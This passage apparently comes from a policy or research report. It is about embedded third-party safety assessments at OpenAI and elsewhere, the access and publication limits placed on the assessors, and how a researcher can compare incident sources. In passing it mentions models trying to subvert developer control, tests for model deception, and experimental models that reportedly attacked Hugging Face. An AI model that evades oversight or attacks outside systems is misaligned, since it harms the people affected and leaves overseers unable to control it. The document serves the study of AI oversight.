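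OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four assessors, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of these assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its safety framework.

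The fourth assessor, the nonprofit lab Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

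One of the terms bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious problem for incident research. The models that attacked Hugging Face in the best-known incident so far were experimental, so a public report under the same terms could leave out that kind of model.

Conversations with staff are restricted as well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the interview terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, and a researcher can then code the item as missing instead of assuming that nothing was wrong.

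Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

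The sources differ mainly in what a researcher outside the company or agency can learn:

| Source | What it records | Who sees the full record | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | Incidents above a high threshold of harm | California's Office of Emergency Services | Individual reports and company names |
| EU Code of Practice | Model reports and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Most of the reports; summaries appear where needed |
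| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including of automated AI research | METR's team, within its access | Information that Anthropic redacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Transluce and a board committee | Redacted information and all results on internal-only models |

This access allows deeper inspection, but it varies between companies. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable, and most other developers have no such program. A study that uses the evaluators' findings should record how many people had access, to what, and for how long, and compare companies only where these are similar.

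METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to equal inspection. METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, all over the same month, February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning. METR also states that, except where noted, no company redacted information important to its conclusions.

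The four companies in METR's assessment are too few for a validation. Suppose their ranking in the assessment perfectly matched their ranking by vagueness score. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders, so chance would produce a perfect match one time in 24, and either a perfect match or a perfect reversal one time in 12. With six companies, chance would produce a perfect match or reversal only one time in 360. Getting two more developers to accept the same inspection in the same month would therefore help a validation more than scoring another hundred commitments from these four.
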